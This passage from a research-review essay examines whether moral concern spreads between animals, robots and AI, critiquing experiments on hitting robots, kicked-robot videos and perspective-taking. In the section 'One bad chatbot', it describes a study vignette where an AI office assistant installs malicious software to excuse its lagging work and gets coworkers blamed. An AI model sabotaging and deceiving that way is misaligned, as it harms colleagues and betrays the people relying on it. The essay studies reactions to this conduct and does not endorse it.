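
An impure measure can also exaggerate the link. People who care about animals may dislike waste more than others do, perhaps because they also care about the environment. If concern for animals correlated at .30 with dislike of waste, the correlation with the delay would be:

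r = (.20 × .50) + (.30 × .50) = .25

More than half of this correlation would have nothing to do with the robot's welfare. One participant in Glasgow said that smashing a toaster would be senseless too, because engineers had worked hard to design it. An animal lover who felt the same way would wait a long time before hitting Pepper, and an observer could easily mistake the delay for moral concern.

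Riddoch and Cross also compared the ten people who spoke of a bond or friendship with Pepper to the other 55. The groups did not differ significantly in empathy, tendency to anthropomorphise or negative attitudes to robots, but with only ten people in one group, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference. The researchers don't report whether empathic people took longer to stand up, which would test the Hexbug result more directly. Their data are public, so anyone could check this.

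Riddoch concludes that researchers shouldn't use reaction time alone to measure how much people like a robot. The same seems true for measuring moral concern. Refusing to hit a robot is stronger evidence of concern than hesitating, because the person has to resist pressure to obey, but people can also refuse because they dislike waste.

### Kicked robots and moral foundations

Videos remove the pressure to obey, since viewers don't have to do anything. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each of 201 people one of three online videos lasting about 35 seconds. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the other two, people laughed at, kicked and pushed either a two-legged robot or a humanoid Unitree G1.

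Participants reported how angry the video made them and how willing they would be to stand next to the robot, befriend it or tell it a secret. They also completed a 20-item questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers subtracted each person's average score for loyalty, authority and sanctity from their average score for care and fairness. They called the result "progressivism" and split the sample at the median.

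The type of robot predicted how angry participants were, but their progressivism did not. People who saw the spider-like robot were about 1.1 points less angry than people who saw either of the other robots, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. They were also less willing to befriend the robot. The only significant difference by progressivism was that more progressive participants were more willing to be near the robot or touch it (5.97 against 5.46). The effect of the robot's type did not depend significantly on progressivism.

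Yang and colleagues conclude that how human-like a robot is determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, and that people's moral foundations shape how they reason about it. The claim about reasoning is based on written answers. Whatever their moral foundations, people who saw the spider-like robot mostly dismissed the moral question and said that property law was enough. Among those who saw the more human-like robots, less progressive people tended to criticise the attackers' character. More progressive people did too, but were also more likely to say that robots should be protected if they become sentient.

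The evidence for the first half of the conclusion is flawed because the videos differed in more than the robots' appearance. Only the attackers of the two more human-like robots laughed while kicking them, so viewers may have been angry at bullies rather than concerned about a victim. A fair test would show the same people doing the same thing to each robot. The second half is plausible, but the researchers identified themes without testing whether the groups differed in how often they mentioned each one. A person's reasons may also be hard to classify, since someone who thinks kicking a robot shows bad character may also feel sorry for the robot.

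Participants also described how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal. Nearly all the less progressive viewers of the spider-like robot drew a sharp distinction between robots and animals, and one explained that an animal is "a living, breathing thing". Some viewers of the more human-like robots saw a similarity. One felt bad for the robot as if it were a mistreated pet, and another wanted robots to have the same protection from mistreatment as animals.

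Each of these people gave an answer about both an animal and a robot, but we can't tell from their answers whether people who care more about animals also care more about robots. Almost everybody condemns tearing the legs off an animal, so the question doesn't separate people who care a great deal about animals from people who care a little. The Speciesism Scale would separate them much better.

### An experiment with a robot and an expensive object

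A better experiment would have participants complete the Speciesism Scale a few days beforehand, as in the switch-off test suggested in the previous section. Adding a measure of empathic concern and some unrelated questions would help disguise the experiment's purpose.

In the laboratory, participants would meet a robot and see an object that nobody thinks can feel, such as a professional camera. The two should be equally expensive and equally easy to repair, and participants should know this. Each person would then say how many minutes of a dull task they would do to avoid hitting the robot, and how many to avoid hitting the camera. The experimenter would pick one answer at random and act on it, but stop anyone about to strike. Because participants would give both answers before anything happened, they couldn't learn from the first request that the second was a trick.

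Measuring how many minutes of boredom people will accept to spare a robot has an advantage over timing how long they hesitate to hit it, because confusion can lengthen only the hesitation. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes doctoral research by Marieke Wieringa that offered people a similar choice. They readily shook a silent robot but chose a boring task instead if the robot cried out. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* reports that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that pretended to be distressed. Neither result shows whether the people who spared the robot also cared more about animals.

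If less speciesist people gave up more minutes for the robot but not for the camera, thrift or dislike of waste would be hard to use as an explanation. If they gave up more for both by the same amount, the result could be explained without concern for the robot. If speciesism made no difference to either, the researchers would still need to check the participants who thought the robot might be able to feel, since the others could care about all suffering but not think the robot suffers.

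The camera also allows a statistical correction. Suppose that concern for animals correlates at .20 with the minutes given up for the robot and .15 with those given up for the camera, and that the two sets of minutes correlate at .60. Holding the camera answers constant, the correlation between concern for animals and sparing the robot is:

partial r = (.20 − .15 × .60) / √[(1 − .15²) × (1 − .60²)] = .11 / .79 ≈ .14

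The experiment would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this, several times as many as either mallet experiment had.

Separate studies have already done most parts of the experiment described above. *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?* (Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to using all the comparisons at once. The same participants watched clips of a person, a cat, several robots and everyday objects, including a smartphone, being pushed or thrown. Their reactions differed depending on the victim, but this is again a result about averages. The table compares the main studies with the proposed experiment.

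| Study | Concern for animals | Action towards a robot | Object for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darling and colleagues | No measure | Hitting a toy robot | None |
| Riddoch and Cross | No measure | Standing up to hit Pepper | None |
| Yang and colleagues | An open question, with no score | None (video) | None |
| Mattiassi and colleagues | Reactions to a mistreated cat | None (video) | Smartphone and toy cube |
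| AIMS | A two-item score | None (survey) | None |

An older study of a toy dinosaur robot also included an object for comparison. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers became agitated when they watched someone abuse the robot, and another 14 people watched videos in a brain scanner. Those videos showed a human, the robot and an inanimate object, according to Popular Science's *Humans Can Feel Empathy Toward Robots* (2013). The volunteers only watched, so they never had to give anything up for the robot.

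No published experiment seems to combine a validated measure of concern for animals with a behavioural test on a robot, with or without the object. Adding the six speciesism items to a larger version of the Hexbug experiment would be an inexpensive start. The full experiment would also need care, because being asked to hit a robot can upset people. One participant in Glasgow felt ready to cry, and Riddoch reports that the experimenter also found it very stressful to repeatedly watch people in distress.

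## Does raising concern for animals raise concern for robots?

We can't tell from the correlation in AIMS whether a film about pigs that makes people care more about animals would also make them care more about machines. A shared trait such as sympathy could make people care about both, even if raising concern for one has no effect on concern for the other. Or caring about machines may lead people to care about animals, in which case raising concern for animals wouldn't raise concern for machines. To find out, researchers would have to raise concern for animals in a random half of a sample and then compare how much the two halves care about machines.

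Any spillover is probably small. Suppose the true correlation is .20, entirely because concern for animals causes concern for AI. If the film raised concern for animals by half a standard deviation, it would raise concern for AI by only .20 × .50 = .10 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If only half of the correlation were causal, they would need about 12,500.

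### Imagining the life of a pig or a digital worker

In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested whether people care more about a being after imagining how it feels. They ran one experiment about a pig and one about an AI, both with Americans recruited through Prolific.

In the pig experiment, 271 people read an article about a farmed pig that lived in a crowded indoor space, suffered physically and mentally, and was sent to slaughter. Beforehand, the researchers asked a third of them to imagine how the pig felt and to "feel the full impact of what the pig has been through". They asked another third to stay objective and detached, and gave the rest no instructions.

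The other experiment had the same three groups, with 273 people in total. They read about an emulation, a digital mind made by scanning a human brain and modeling it in software. This one worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions that harmed it psychologically, until it became obsolete and its owners shut it down.

The table shows the average ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7. Higher speciesism and substratism scores mean less concern.

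| Rating | Imagined its feelings | No instructions | Stayed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Concern for farmed animals | 5.13 | 4.89 | 5.00 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

The instructions had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings. People did pay attention to them, since those told to imagine the pig's feelings reported focusing on its feelings much more than those told to stay objective (4.17 out of 5, against 2.73). But the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Compared with no instructions, imagining the pig's feelings could have done anything from lowering concern for farmed pigs by 0.05 points to raising it by 0.85.

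The experiments also tested only the effect of the instructions. All three groups read a sad article, which may have raised concern in all of them. There was no group that read nothing to compare them with. The charity's film is more like the article than like the instructions.

### Effects that may have cancelled out

Participants who imagined the being's feelings did report more empathic concern, which the researchers measured as their average rating of six emotions such as compassion and tenderness. They also reported more self-other overlap, or closeness to the being, which they rated by choosing one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. People who scored higher on either measure tended to show more moral concern.

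An indirect effect is the instruction's effect on such a feeling multiplied by the feeling's link with moral concern. The direct effect is what remains, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The table compares people told to imagine the being's feelings with people told to stay objective. Some signs are reversed from the published ones so that a positive number always means more concern among those told to imagine the being's feelings.

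| Concern for | Through empathic concern | Through self-other overlap | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | .09 | .07 | −.11 | .06 |
| Farmed animals | .08 | .09 | −.13 | .04 |
| All animals (low speciesism) | .04 | .07 | −.16 | −.04 |
| Emulations | .07 | .05 | −.14 | −.03 |
| All artificial beings (low substratism) | .04 | .05 | −.02 | .07 |

For farmed animals, the sum is .08 + .09 − .13 = .04. (Some other rows are off by .01 because of rounding.) All ten indirect effects were significant, as were the direct effects for farmed animals, all animals and emulations, but none of the total effects were significant.

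Ladak and colleagues suggest that staying objective has its own benefit, which offset the benefit of empathy. Perhaps people who stay detached reason their way to the conclusion that species or material shouldn't matter. But the negative direct effects could also be a statistical artefact, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the feelings. Someone who already cared about pigs would probably feel more compassion for this one whatever the instructions, which would make the link between compassion and concern look too strong. The estimated indirect effects would then be too large, and because the direct and indirect effects add up to a total near zero, the direct effect would be too negative. If the true indirect effects on concern for farmed animals were half as large as estimated, for example, the direct effect would shrink from −.13 to about −.05.

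The researchers advise caution about reading the link between feelings and concern as causal. When they also accounted for participants' own distress, the effects through empathic concern on speciesism and substratism were no longer significant.

The evidence is even weaker when the comparison is with people who received no instructions. In that comparison, the indirect effects were a little over half as large in the pig experiment, and between .01 and .03 in the emulation experiment, where none were significant. People also found the emulation's story much less believable than the pig's (2.51 versus 4.32 out of 5). Asking people to imagine a machine's feelings may not work well if they doubt the story.

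### From one pig to all animals, but not to machines

The indirect effects extended from the pig to animals in general, and from the emulation to artificial beings in general. Neither result tests whether concern spreads from animals to machines. The people who read about the pig also rated dogs, other people, their family, trees and rocks, but no machines.

The emulation experiment comes closer to answering this question because participants also rated dogs and farmed pigs. But the researchers averaged these ratings with those for people, family, trees and rocks to measure general moral concern. Controlling for this average hardly changed the effects of imagining the emulation's feelings, so the researchers conclude that the effects were specific to artificial beings. In the pig experiment, the same kind of adjustment reduced the effects by about a third, which suggests that some of the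 extra concern was general.

The data are public, so anyone could check whether imagining the emulation's feelings changed concern for farmed pigs. But the instruction to imagine them didn't raise concern for emulations overall, so there was little or no extra concern that could have extended to pigs. The data are better suited to testing whether people who care more about farmed pigs also care more about emulations, since all 273 people rated both on the same scale. The correlation between those ratings would be direct evidence.

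### Dog owners and robot dogs

There seems to be no published experiment that raised people's concern for animals and then measured their concern for AI. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) describes the study that spillover researchers cite most often for this link, in which Chernyak and Gary found that 5- and 7-year-olds with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did.

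This could be spillover, but Chernyak and Gary didn't decide which children had dogs, and families that get a dog may already be gentler or more interested in animals. Children may also apply habits they learned with a dog, such as not pulling its tail, to anything shaped like a dog, without thinking that the robot can suffer. Even if it is spillover, it may depend on how much the robot resembles an animal. Manoli and Pauketat point out that concern for a dog might extend to a robot dog but not to a language model, which has no body, and that there is little evidence about machines so unlike animals.

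*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) briefly mentions a different approach by Lima and colleagues, who tested several ways to increase support for AI rights, including telling people about the rights of other nonhuman entities. This tests whether a precedent persuades people. A person could come to find AI rights less strange without caring any more about the entities that already have rights.

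Some teachers use robots to change how children treat animals. In *Pawsitive patch*, Voysey, Baillie and colleagues used a robot dog to teach 104 children aged 10 and 11 about dogs' feelings and needs, and found the lessons effective overall. In a similar programme about rabbits, children who worked with interactive mechanical rabbits improved more than those who worked with soft toys, including in their understanding that rabbits are sentient and their attitudes to cruelty. But the robots were aids for teaching about animals, so a child could learn from a mechanical rabbit that real rabbits feel pain and still see the machine as a toy.

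Researchers could test more directly whether concern for AI spreads to animals by first raising participants' concern for an AI and then giving them the Speciesism Scale. They could raise this concern by emphasising the AI's human-likeness, autonomy or capacity for experience, as earlier studies did according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025).

### One bad chatbot

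There is much better evidence that attitudes spread from one AI to others. Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments about an office assistant, which was either an AI or a human. Some participants read that the assistant had installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and that this got coworkers into trouble. Others read that the assistant had installed ordinary software and done the job.

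Participants then rated statements about how the assistant and others like it deserve to be treated, such as with respect. The first experiment, with 720 people, asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. The second, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the group the assistant belonged to.

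| Group | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 |

The researchers conclude that one AI's bad behaviour lowers concern for all AIs, but that the same isn't true of humans. The claim about AIs is well supported, but the claim about humans is doubtful because ratings of humans fell too. The researchers report that this drop wasn't significant (p = .47), but their published figures put it at about 3.5 times its standard error. Ratings of humans vary little because nearly everyone rates humans close to the maximum. Relative to the variation in each set of ratings, the drops were similar, at about .45 standard deviations for AIs and .39 for humans.

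These results show that a short story about one member of a category can change moral concern for the whole category. But they don't suggest that concern for animals would easily extend to machines. Someone who reads about a malicious chatbot learns, or thinks they learn, something about what other chatbots might do, while an article about a pig's suffering contains no information about machines.

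Trying to change attitudes to one AI can also affect people in opposite ways. Manoli and Pauketat describe an experiment by Wullenkord and colleagues in which people who already disliked robots disliked them more after contact with one. If a film about pigs made some people care more about machines and others care less, average concern for machines could stay the same.

### From robots to human groups

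Psychologists have tested whether thinking about robots changes attitudes to other groups of humans. The results conflict:

- **Less prejudice.** *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* reports six studies with about 3,300 participants. Reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice against human outgroups, apparently because differences of race and religion seemed less important next to machines.
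- **More prejudice.** Gamez-Djokic and Waytz combined 12 studies with 31,581 participants in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. People who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants. APS's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of their experiments, in which participants had to choose whom to lay off. They laid off a larger share of immigrants if the reason was automation than if it was restructuring.
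- **No change.** Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Telling people that automation threatened jobs more than immigration or trade did not change their views on either.

The studies may disagree because robots can remind people either of what all humans share or of how scarce jobs are. In both cases, people see the robots as rivals rather than as beings that deserve moral concern, so the studies are about how feelings of threat spread, rather than how concern spreads.

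Making machines seem more human might even harm people. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments on AI with strong or weak social and emotional skills. The researchers worry that the more human the AI seems, the more real people seem like machines. Nobody seems to have tested whether views of animals change too. If they do, a campaign that raised concern for AI by stressing its emotions could lower concern for animals.

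### Does cruelty to robots spread?

People who are cruel to robots may also be cruel to animals, for either of two reasons. Some people may be cruel in general, or hitting a robot may make an otherwise kind person crueller. Darling's argument for protecting robots requires the second explanation. A survey that found a correlation between the two kinds of cruelty would fit both explanations.

To separate them, researchers could randomly assign some people to mistreat a lifelike robot several times over a few weeks, and others to hit a punchbag equally hard. The punchbag would help rule out the possibility that hitting anything makes people more aggressive. Some time later, in a seemingly unrelated setting, they would measure how patiently each person handled a restless dog, under supervision, or how much each person gave to an animal shelter. If the people who had mistreated the robot were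 less patient or gave less, that would support the claim.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses the term "risk of depravity" for the danger that cruelty to AIs will make people crueler to each other, and treats it as an empirical hypothesis. It cites in support a review by Guingrich and Graziano (2024), who argue that how people perceive an AI's mind affects how they treat it, which in turn affects how they treat other humans. But even if both links exist, it doesn't follow that cruelty spreads. In an experiment that Manoli and Pauketat describe, people who interacted with a helpful robot gave more to other humans. People may therefore copy a robot's kindness, but the experiment doesn't show that their own cruelty to a robot would carry over to anyone else.

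Most other studies of robot abuse measure what onlookers think of it. In research by Bartneck and Keijsers that Harris and Anthis reviewed, people rated abusing a robot and abusing a human as about equally unacceptable. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), some people who watched videos of robot abuse saw it as a sign of how cruel humans can be. So people treat cruelty to a robot as evidence of bad character, and they could be right even if mistreating robots doesn't affect anyone's character.

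Hearing about cruelty to a robot may increase concern for it. Pauketat describes an experiment in which some people read about a scientist who deliberately abused a sophisticated social robot. These readers credited the robot with more of a mind, and more capacity to feel pain, than people who read that the scientist had done the job well. People who abuse a robot themselves might react differently, because they have a reason to decide that it felt nothing, much as people judge animals used for food to be less capable of suffering.
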